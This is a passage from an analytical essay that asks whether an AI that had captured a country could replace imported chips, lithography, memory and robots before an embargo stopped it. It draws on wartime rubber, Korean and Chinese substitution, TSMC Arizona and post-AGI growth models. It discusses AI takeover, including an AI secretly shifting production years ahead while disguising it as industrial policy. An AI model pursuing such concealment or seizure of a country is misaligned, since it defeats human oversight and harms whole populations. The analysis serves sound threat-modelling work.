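Standard Oil wanted to make butadiene from petroleum, using a process no one had tried at scale. Officials later added plants that used alcohol, which were simpler and cheaper to build. The three big alcohol plants opened in 1943 and soon exceeded their planned output, while the three largest petroleum plants started only in 1944 and produced less than planned. By June 1944, alcohol plants had supplied three-quarters of all the butadiene, and Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead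 that month without them.

Field disputes the usual view of the US synthetic rubber programme as a miracle. Standard Oil's plan was ready by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, cancelled it three months later to save money. Work had not started on any butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Large-scale production came about three years after the plan. Field also calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, a little over a third of the cost of the programme.

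Congress also paid for plantations of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. The shrub takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much.

The United States never became fully self-sufficient in rubber. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product, and the stock of natural rubber fell from 634,000 tons in April 1942 to under 94,000 at the end of 1944. Shipments from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, kept it from running out. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the country also used about half as much rubber in 1942 as in 1941, partly because the government rationed petrol to save tyres.

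Chips would be much harder to replace than rubber was. The rubber programme had two main ingredients and a known recipe, and American factories could build nearly all the equipment. A captured country would also have no outside supplier to cover the shortfall, as Ceylon did with natural rubber.

Even the United States, a rich economy, had to choose what to build first. The Rubber Survey Committee, which reported to President Roosevelt in 1942, stressed that the synthetic rubber programme needed priority access to materials if it was to succeed on time. An AI trying to replace 50 classes of machine at once would face many more such choices.

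### South Korea and three Japanese materials

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. They were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist for EUV machines; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in flexible screens. South Korea bought about 90% of its photoresist and polyimide from Japan, and nearly half of its hydrogen fluoride.

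South Korean companies replaced the hydrogen fluoride quickly. Soulbrain, which already made the chemical, expanded its plant and was producing a very pure liquid form in volume by January 2020. SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in June. Imports from Japan fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020, although South Korean firms still bought much of the raw acid from China.

EUV photoresist took longer to replace than hydrogen fluoride. A version from the Korean company Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests in December 2021, about two and a half years after the controls began, but South Korea still bought most of its EUV photoresist from Japan in 2022. Purifying hydrogen fluoride means removing known contaminants, and a laboratory can measure the result, whereas a photoresist maker has to find a recipe by trial and error and then adjust it to the customer's machines.

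No South Korean fab stopped production. Japan soon approved shipments, and Samsung bought more photoresist from a plant in Belgium that a Japanese company partly owned. Because supplies kept arriving, South Korea had little need to rush the last stages of replacing Japanese photoresist. Under a real embargo, it might have replaced it faster, but it might also have lost production while it tried. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

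### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began building it in 2021. Volume production started in late 2024, four and a half years after the announcement. In 2023 the company warned that it lacked workers skilled enough to install the machines, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. By mid-2024, about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from there. TSMC says the yield now matches that of its Taiwanese fabs.

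TSMC's Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips and has begun to contribute to profits, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The fab's products include Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in BOL News' *Trump to headline TSMC's next expansion Phoenix operations event in Arizona*.

TSMC's next Arizona fabs will still trail its fabs in Taiwan. 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that TSMC has finished the second fab's building, is installing machines and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. That fab will make 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC has made in Taiwan since late 2022. Chen reports that machines will start to arrive at a third fab in September 2027.

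Demand for AI chips has greatly enlarged TSMC's Arizona project. The company first planned to spend $12 billion in the state, but has now pledged $265 billion in the United States. The groundbreaking for the fifth phase is scheduled for 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) describes the most recent addition.

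More money has not brought new fabs into production much sooner. TSMC has also applied for a tax break on a possible site in Texas, where construction would begin in 2027 and production in 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. The site would start with 2-nanometre chips, about six years after TSMC began making them in volume in Taiwan. Machines and equipment make up 62 per cent of the planned cost.

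TSMC's work in Arizona covers only the first two tasks of onshoring. The plant gets its lithography machines from ASML and many of its materials from Asia. When Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix in October 2025, TSMC still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to open a plant in Arizona in 2028. The United States could therefore make the processors at home years before it could package them into finished AI chips.

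### China's drive for self-sufficiency

China has gone further in replacing imports because its suppliers have withheld more from it. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, cut the company off from TSMC in September 2020, and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all of China in October 2022.

**Processors.** In August 2023, three years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC. TSMC began producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. One of SMIC's leaders, Liang Mong-song, brought extensive experience from his time as a senior researcher at TSMC. SMIC made the chips on foreign machines, so China had copied the manufacturing process but not the equipment.

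The yield rose slowly. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI processors worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. A fab with a 40 per cent yield needs twice as many wafers as one with an 80 per cent yield to make the same number of working chips.

**Memory.** CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, started in 2016 with designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German firm, and began selling chips in 2019. High-bandwidth memory has taken CXMT longer. SK Hynix started mass-producing a version called HBM3 in 2022, while CXMT was aiming to do so in 2026. A lack of foreign high-bandwidth memory would therefore limit how many AI chips Huawei could finish.

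China has made uneven progress with chipmaking tools. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition tools. KLA mainly makes inspection tools, so it is easy to outsell in those categories. China is much further behind in lithography.

The Shanghai company SMEE, founded in 2002, showed two lithography machines at a trade fair in November 2026. HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* reports SMEE's claim that Chinese firms make over 90 per cent of the key parts and that the machines are available for work more than 92 per cent of the time. Both are dry machines that use longer wavelengths than immersion DUV and suit older chips. A researcher quoted in the article warned that a supply chain needs more than one machine, and that the hard part is getting all the tools on a production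 line to work together at a good yield and cost.

China's first immersion DUV machines come from Aishengna, a state-owned company formed in 2023. ASML shipped its first immersion machines in about 2004. Potkin reports in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna absorbed teams from SMEE and another lithography firm, and that SMIC and CXMT are among the expected buyers. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a handful of tools doesn't prove that the tools can process thousands of wafers accurately, quickly and reliably.

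**EUV.** A secret project in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips when the report came out. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

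The project depends on foreign skill and parts. Former ASML engineers work there under false names, and Reuters' sources say copying the machine would have been almost impossible without them. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. Some parts come from old ASML machines and others from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The biggest gap is in the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss.

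ASML took 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype, in 2001, to the first commercial chips, in 2019. China would take five years to do the same if it finished by 2030. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works.

South Korean academics are more sceptical. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports doubts that China can build a viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China may be publicising its progress to persuade the United States that US controls are pointless. Both sides may be biased, since people inside the project have reason to sound hopeful and South Korea's chip industry competes with China's.

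The 15-watt light source shown in Shanghai gives a rough check on these dates. Its maker expects commercial use in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's sources produced about 15 watts around 2011, eight years before the first commercial EUV chips. At ASML's pace, China would have commercial EUV chips in about 2034. Reuters gives no figure for the Shenzhen prototype's source, which may be stronger.

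iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reported on 25 November that EUVIC Optics, another Chinese start-up with a prototype light source, had raised about $7 million. ASML spends several hundred times that on research every year. EUVIC plans to use solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones, and to build its mirror from many small pieces. It says the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop photoresists, both of which need less light than mass production.

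### What made some replacements faster

| Replacement | Start of the effort | Time to useful output | What the country still imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, South Korea | Japanese controls, July 2019 | 6 to 11 months | Raw acid, mostly from China |
| Synthetic rubber, United States | Loss of Asian rubber, early 1942 | 1 year, or 2 for very large output | Natural rubber for blending |
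| EUV photoresist, South Korea | Japanese controls, July 2019 | 2.5 years | Most of its EUV photoresist |
| 7-nanometre-class processors, China | Huawei's loss of TSMC, September 2020 | 3 years | Lithography machines and many materials |
| 4-nanometre processors, Arizona | TSMC's announcement, May 2020 | 4.5 years | Lithography machines, materials and packaging |
| EUV machines, China | Government programme, about 2019 | 9 to 11 years if the project meets its targets | Japanese parts and pieces of old ASML machines |
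| Immersion DUV machines, China | SMEE's founding, 2002 | About 24 years, with testing still to finish | Important parts, mostly from Japan |

These times are only roughly comparable because the starting points differ. SMEE, for example, worked on immersion machines at less than full effort for at least some of the 24 years, because Chinese fabs could buy better ones from ASML.

The countries that succeeded quickly already knew the technique. Soulbrain made hydrogen fluoride before the controls, and chemists understood GR-S before Pearl Harbor. Prior knowledge also mattered a lot for butadiene. American plants that made it from alcohol succeeded about a year before the largest petroleum plants, although both served the same urgent purpose.

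When a technique depended on tacit skill, bringing in people who had it saved time. TSMC moved hundreds of its own staff to Arizona, SMIC recruited from TSMC, and the Shenzhen project recruited from ASML. A captured country could not easily recruit abroad under an embargo, but it could use foreign experts already on its soil. In the United States, these would include TSMC's engineers in Phoenix and ASML's in San Diego.

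Warning time helps only if a government uses it. Solo (1958), in *Synthetic Rubber*, calls rubber the most vulnerable of America's strategic imports in 1939, but the country entered the war without a large synthetic rubber plant. China used its warning better by buying foreign chipmaking machines before each new set of export controls. An AI secretly planning to capture a country could start moving production there years before an embargo and present this as ordinary industrial policy. TSMC's expansion in Arizona, for example, has aroused no suspicion of such a plan.

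Countries also replaced imports faster when they accepted worse goods. American drivers accepted synthetic tyres, and Huawei used slow, expensive processors that no company with access to TSMC would have bought.

Seven cases can't show how much each of these factors matters, because the factors occur together. EUV machines, for instance, depend heavily on tacit skill and also have unusually many suppliers.

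Premise 5 requires shortages to halt the AI's programme before replacements arrive (*S* < *R*). It seems sound for leading-edge fabs, which would probably run for no more than about a year on their stocks. Only replacement hydrogen fluoride and the first batches of synthetic rubber arrived within that time. The premise is weaker for data centres, because about half of their chips would probably still work after seven years. China took three years to replace some of the processors Huawei had lost, though it used foreign machines to make them.

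### What self-sufficiency would cost

In 2021 Varas and colleagues estimated that giving every major region its own complete chip industry, large enough for its current needs, would cost at least $1 trillion in initial investment plus $45 billion to $125 billion a year, and would raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. NDTV reported that the United States alone would account for up to $450 billion of the initial investment.

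The Boston Consulting Group wrote the study with the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. Those companies sell all over the world and were asking for subsidies at the time. The study recommends open trade and a $50 billion incentive programme, and rejects full self-sufficiency as too expensive. The industry had reason to make self-sufficiency look costly, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

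Later work has mostly repeated the estimate. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) restates it. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* does too, and adds that separation would cost China more than the United States. World chip sales have roughly doubled since 2019, the year of the study's data, so the cost is probably higher now.

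Even so, a large captured country could probably afford it. The world already spends almost $1 trillion a year on AI equipment. Varas and colleagues also found that much of the extra cost of a fab in America comes from Asian governments' larger subsidies, which affect who pays but not how much steel or labour the fab needs. Time is the harder problem, since China has spent heavily on lithography for years and still cannot buy Zeiss's mirrors or make equivalents.

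### Making do with older chips

These dates would matter less if the captured country didn't need the best chips. The next table compares three Nvidia processors, using the company's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI.

| Chip | Process | Trillion operations a second | Power | Chips needed to match one H100 | Power needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 125 | 300 W | 7.9 | 2,370 W |
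| A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 400 W | 3.2 | 1,270 W |
| H100 | 4 nm | 989 | 700 W | 1 | 700 W |

The three processors are almost the same size, so a country making A100s would need about three times as many wafers as one making H100s for the same amount of computing. Its data centres would also use nearly twice as much electricity. Some of the improvement comes from better design, which an older fab could also use, so the penalty for using a 7-nanometre process is probably smaller than the table suggests.

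Electricity would not be the main obstacle for a large country. If a captured United States had data centres that drew 30 gigawatts with H100s, the same work would take about 54 gigawatts with A100s, or 11 per cent of American generation, and about 100 gigawatts with V100s, or 20 per cent. A small country that imports its fuel would find it harder to supply the extra power.

The number of wafers the country needs depends on the AI's aims. Suppose it only wants to maintain a stock of 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly the American total, and loses 10 per cent a year. It must then make 1.2 million H100-equivalents annually. A wafer has room for about 60 processors of this size. At a yield of 40 per cent, 24 of them work, and together they equal about 7.5 H100s. The country would therefore need 160,000 wafers a year, or about 13,000 a month. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona fab for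 20,000 a month, so one such fab would be enough.

Keeping pace with the outside states would be much harder. Adding 17 million H100-equivalents a year, about as many as the whole world has now, would take roughly 190,000 wafers a month, the output of nearly ten fabs of that size. The outside states would also be making newer chips that need fewer wafers and less power for the same work.

Older processes can also make the chips that much of the rest of an economy needs. Motors, sensors, power supplies and many weapons use chips that SMEE's dry lithography machines might be able to print. A captured China could therefore keep building robots and drones long before it mastered EUV, as long as it had the other materials.

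But even older AI chips need fast memory. Each A100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so making 3.8 million A100s a year, enough to replace 1.2 million H100s, would take 19 million stacks. If a captured country gave up on EUV, memory rather than lithography might take the longest to replace. A captured United States would have Micron's designs and many of its engineers, but would have to rebuild much of Micron's foreign production at home. TSMC took four and a half years to make a similar move, even with every foreign supplier willing to help.

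## How far advanced AI could speed up onshoring

Human engineers did the work in every past case of onshoring, from wartime rubber to China's lithography machines, but a captured country would have AI to do much of that work. If the AI matched good engineers at design, planning and fault-finding, and ran as thousands of copies, premise 5 might be false even where past cases support it.

Nobody seems to have modelled such an AI working under an embargo. The closest studies cover ordinary economies after *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. They are mostly about how fast a country with AGI could grow, and much less about what would happen if its suppliers cut it off.

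### How one country might outgrow the others

In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether the leading AI country could come to produce over 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would supply more labour and produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson illustrates this with a formula:

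*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

*Y*₀ is the output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and one country starts with 60 of the world's 100 units of output. That country grows at 6 per cent a year at first, while the rest of the world, with 40 units, grows at 4 per cent.

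| Years | Leading country | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output after 16.7 years, so it could hold only for a limited time. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade sets a threshold for this argument. Countries that trade freely with each other grow like a single economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves. It would need more than half. Davidson thinks AI could take it there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he puts the American share after a similar rise at about 70 per cent. (Eight times a quarter would be impossible, but an eightfold rise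 in the ratio of American to other output, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent.)

A captured United States with today's share would therefore be the smaller bloc, and a coalition that kept trading internally would grow faster.

### When the embargoed side loses more

Davidson's reply to the objection that no country is self-sufficient assumes that a break in trade would hurt all countries equally. If output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, a country with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent. An embargo would probably hurt the captured country more than the outside states, because they could keep trading with one another and would have most of the world's suppliers.

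If the captured country's output is divided by *c* and everyone else's by *o*, the country ends up with more than half of world output only if its share beforehand was above *c*/(*c* + *o*).

| Captured country's output divided by | Other countries' output divided by | Share the country needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 (no loss) | 75% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 87% |

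In the second case, a country that began with 60 per cent would end up with 43 per cent. Davidson's reply would then fail, at least until the country recovered. But if the country already produced most of the world's output, the outside states might lose more than it did.

A sudden fall in output also need not be permanent, because factories that stop for lack of a part can restart when it arrives. Davidson thinks a leading country would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell and only its growth slowed. An AI could do that while its capture of the country was secret, but not after outside states imposed an embargo.

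Davidson is least certain about technological diffusion, the spread of inventions to other countries. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. To stay ahead, the leading country would have to stop its companies from selling AI services abroad, keep out spies and hackers, and prevent foreigners from taking apart its robots and chips. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power in a coup.

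A captured country could make the same effort, and the embargo would slow copying by outside states because they would no longer receive the country's products. But in lithography, the captured country would be doing the copying. If hacking is as hard to stop as Davidson believes, the AI might steal designs from ASML or Zeiss even during the embargo. It would still lack the tacit skill of the people who build the machines.

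Davidson also expects most robots to be built outside the United States even if America leads in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. If outside states began an embargo at that stage, they would keep most of the robots, as long as the AI didn't control them.

### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of an AI-run industry into three stages:

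1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work while AI watches through cameras and microphones, advises each worker and coordinates whole factories.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace the workers, and factories produce the machines for more factories.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

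Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs, which multiply to 12. A captured country could start quickly because this stage needs little new equipment. The gain would help it put up buildings, expand power stations and make more of whatever it already produced. But a country that made no EUV machines would have to learn to build one before better-organised workers could increase production.

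In the second stage, they expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first. The world's robot count most recently took six years to double. One of their two estimates compares the value American manufacturers add in a year, $2.6 trillion in 2022, with the value of the manufacturers' buildings and machines, $5.4 trillion (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, and AI management might cut this to a year or less.

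The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months. Having to build new factories, and build them fast, lengthens the doubling time from five months to between one and two years, but replacing human engineers with cheap AI shortens it to about one year.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as engineers learn to make robots more cheaply. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, nine doublings would take a little over five years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75) and multiply the number of robots by 512. They suggest that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A country with factories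 that could grow that fast might have no use for EUV machines, but the comparison with animals doesn't show how to build such factories.

### How fast an automated economy could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) bases a similar estimate on more detailed data. It uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. It combines these with data on each industry's buildings and machines to estimate how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into expansion and robots did the work.

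An economy with a single product shows how the method works. Suppose producing $100 of output a year requires $75 of buildings and machines, uses up $50 of materials and wears out $5 of machinery. If the remaining $45 is continuously reinvested in new capacity, the economy grows at 45/75, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in about 1.2 years (ln 2/0.6).

Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), does the same for the whole economy:

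*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output. Per dollar of output, *A* gives the materials each industry uses, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the buildings and machines. The solution is the largest growth rate *g* at which all the industries can expand together.

Output doubles in 1.1 years if labour is free and factories keep today's working hours. Counting the cost of $30,000 robots and the chips to control them raises this to 1.2 years, or 2.1 years if both cost ten times as much. If factories ran day and night, output would double in under 11 months, but construction time and more expensive mining would bring that back to 1.2 years.

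An economy growing this fast would consist largely of heavy industry. Machinery would make up about 17 per cent of its output, compared with 1 per cent in the United States today. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, while factories switch from consumer goods to machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, holding everyone's consumption at its present level. In its model, machinery and metals output doubles within months. Utilities, mostly electricity, grow most slowly because power stations need so much capital.

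| Output of utilities | Today's working hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that a new plant works as soon as someone pays for it. With realistic construction times and some growth in consumption, the first doubling takes four to five years even if factories run day and night.

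A ruthless AI could not speed up onshoring much by taking more from the population. In the same model, investing more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. Scrapping shops and offices for parts would save at most a few months.

Better methods might help more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, after the transition, the economy could double every four to eight months if industries redesigned their methods for cheap robot labour. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to methods that used more workers and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Chipmakers have no 1947 methods to return to, because chips had not yet been invented.

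Vasco Grilo objects that the analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is (introduction to Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder). The calculation also starts after the hardest research is done, when capable AI and robots are already on sale.

### What these models assume about imports

*The AI Industrial Explosion* bases its estimate that output could double yearly on a closed economy, with no exports or imports, that can make everything its industries use. The estimate therefore describes a captured country that has finished onshoring. The paper's transition model instead assumes that existing trade continues and that domestic factories supply only the growth. Neither calculation shows what happens when an embargo cuts off an import that the country can't make.

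The tables' categories are too broad to show which products a country can't make. The transition model has only 71 sectors, and machinery is one of them, so in the model a country that can build tractors can also build EUV machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds similar maximum growth rates across 18 rich countries, although none of them could make advanced chips alone. That result is good evidence that factories everywhere use similar amounts of capital, but it doesn't show which factories each country lacks.

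Readers of the series raised a related objection. One thought that advanced chip production would probably limit growth, and another suggested that EUV lithography would be hard to expand quickly, but production of older types of chip would not. The author doubted that chips would be a bottleneck, since they are a small part of the capital the economy needs. But he accepted that he might have missed one within a larger sector. An embargo makes the objection more serious, because the country would have to create the missing industry before expanding it.

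Economists Jones and Tonetti model automation with such "weak links". Every task is essential in their model, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. The formula used earlier for scarce fuel shows how tight this limit could be. If the supply of an input worth 4 per cent of output stays fixed while everything else grows without limit, output can rise to 25 times its old level with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only to 1.4 times with an elasticity of 0.1. If the embargo cuts supply of the input to a tenth, the limits fall to 2.5 times and 0.14 times. An endless supply of robots would therefore do little for a country short of an input it could hardly replace.

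Binder responds to this argument as it applies to labour. If robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks, the workers doing them could move to the last one, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of people. Missing imports are harder to deal with, because workers who moved into optics still wouldn't know how Zeiss makes its mirrors.

### How long recovery would take

A country whose output has fallen to a third must triple it to recover, which takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). If output doubles every year, recovery takes 1.6 years, but if each doubling takes four years, it takes 6.3. On Binder's path for utilities, where the second doubling is faster than the first, tripling would take roughly 5.4 years at today's working hours, or 3.2 if factories ran day and night.

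These times would be overestimates if most factories were only waiting for one part, because output would jump once the country learned to make it. They would be underestimates if the country could not start growing at all without that part, because it would need several years to replace the part and more time to recover afterwards.

Fast growth also means that each year of delay puts the captured country further behind if outside states are growing too. Suppose the embargo halts its growth for 4.6 years. Outside economies that double every year would be about 24 times larger by the end of that period, compared with 2.2 times larger if they doubled every four years. Even if the captured country could recover quickly in a fast-growing world, it might still be too far behind to matter.

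This would help the outside states only if they had advanced AI they could trust. If they had to shut down their own systems for fear that the captured country's AI controlled them, they might grow at ordinary rates while that country rebuilt. A pause of a few years would then gain them little economically, though it would still give them time to act.

### Work that faster thinking can't shorten

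Onshoring consists partly of thinking and partly of building, waiting and testing. Faster thinking shortens only the first part. If a project normally takes *T* years, thinking accounts for a fraction *f* of the time, and AI thinks *s* times faster, the project takes:

*T* · (*f*/*s* + 1 − *f*)

A ten-year project might consist of six years of thinking and four years of building and testing. Making the thinking ten times faster would shorten the project to 4.6 years, but no speedup in thinking alone could bring it below four.

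| Share of the ten years spent thinking | Time with thinking 10 times faster | Time with thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

Nobody seems to have measured the share for a project like copying an EUV machine. The two kinds of work also overlap, since engineers think while they wait for test results.

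Some of the waiting has physical causes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists several processes that no AI could skip, including waiting for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure and a new fab's yield to slowly rise. It estimates that an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to process. If engineers need 12 trial batches and must see the results of each before designing the next, the trials take about three years.

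AI could still reduce this physical part. It might run several trials in parallel, or learn enough from each one for four batches, which would take a year, to do the work of 12. The series also assumes that AI could make each production cycle a third as long. It gives no experimental evidence for this, and chipmakers already have strong reasons to hurry, so the assumption is probably optimistic for leading-edge fabs.

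Delays also limit how much a growing industry gains from better machines. In a simple model from the same series, machines produce new machines at a rate *k*, but each new one takes τ years to start work, so the industry grows at the rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *k* · *e*^(−*g*τ). Making machines ten times more productive (raising *k* from 0.8 to 8) speeds up growth only about fourfold with a half-year delay, and less than threefold with a two-year delay.

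If 4.6 years is a fair guess for how long a replacement EUV industry would take, premise 5 holds for leading-edge fabs, because they would probably run out of imported supplies within about a year. The captured country would then go more than three years without new leading-edge chips. But if 10 per cent of the chips already in its data centres failed each year, about 63 per cent would still work at the end. The AI would therefore keep most of its original computing power for designing the replacements, and a lack of chips might never halt its programme.

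If the AI settled for older chips made on DUV machines already in the country, it would have fewer unknown techniques to master. A captured United States would have fewer large fabs set up to make these chips than China, but it could convert others.

### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI, which could keep running and copying itself without any humans, is a much more demanding standard. In an *Asterisk* debate with Timothy B. Lee, she says such AI is more likely than not within ten years. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she calls it plausible within five to ten years.

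Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. His doubts come mostly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus, and expected to see them everywhere soon. They worked well and needed no major invention, but they are still uncommon. Self-driving taxis also took far longer to become reliable than their early progress suggested.

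Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go. Their hands lack the human hand's fine sense of touch, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use to a business. Lee expects that producing hundreds of millions of cheap, durable copies will take 10 to 20 years after someone builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities. Until then, he expects companies to use simpler machines that do 99 per cent of a job and hire people for the rest.

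Cotra replies that the robots are limited mainly by poor control, which better AI would improve. Chip companies would profit from training AI on the tacit skills used in fabs, and a very capable AI could work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She also thinks AI might invent small self-copying machines based on biology, which would remove the need for humanoid robots.

For any given number of workers and robots, self-sufficiency is harder within one country than across the world. Lee observes that if the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. AI that was self-sufficient worldwide could put a robot there, but a captured country under embargo would have to find the ore at home, recycle old metal or redesign its products. The same applies to every machine and chemical it lacked. Small countries would find self-sufficiency hardest, because they have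 fewer minerals and fewer specialists for the same long list of products.

A captured country would still have its population, which self-sufficient AI must do without, so it might replace its imports while millions of people still worked in its factories. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society of people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. His doubts about robots are therefore a weaker objection to fast onshoring than to self-sufficient AI. Workers' refusal would be a greater obstacle, particularly if they knew what they were working for.

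### Robots and AI chip engineering today

Most factory robots repeat a few fixed motions. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. China installed 54 per cent of that year's new robots and had over two million in use, so a captured China would start with far more of them than a captured United States. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry.

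Humanoid robots are much rarer. In the debate with Lee, Cotra put production at thousands or tens of thousands, and agreed the robots were not yet very useful. Binder reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. That estimate relies on international supply chains, and a captured United States would struggle to get the rare-earth magnets for the motors.

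In chip engineering, AI has made the clearest progress in design. Google has used it to arrange the components on several generations of its AI chips, although some specialists dispute that it does this better than existing software. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite computer code, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming chip. Such gains would help a captured country get more from old fabs, but it would still need lithography machines.

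Manufacturing is closer to what onshoring requires. In 2023, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research published the results of a contest in which engineers and algorithms competed to find a working recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole at the lowest cost. The best engineer beat nearly all attempts by algorithms alone. Having that engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it cost about half as much as the engineer working alone. AI has improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems could do. The contest also used a simulated etching machine that gave results immediately, while a fab has to test each recipe on real wafers.
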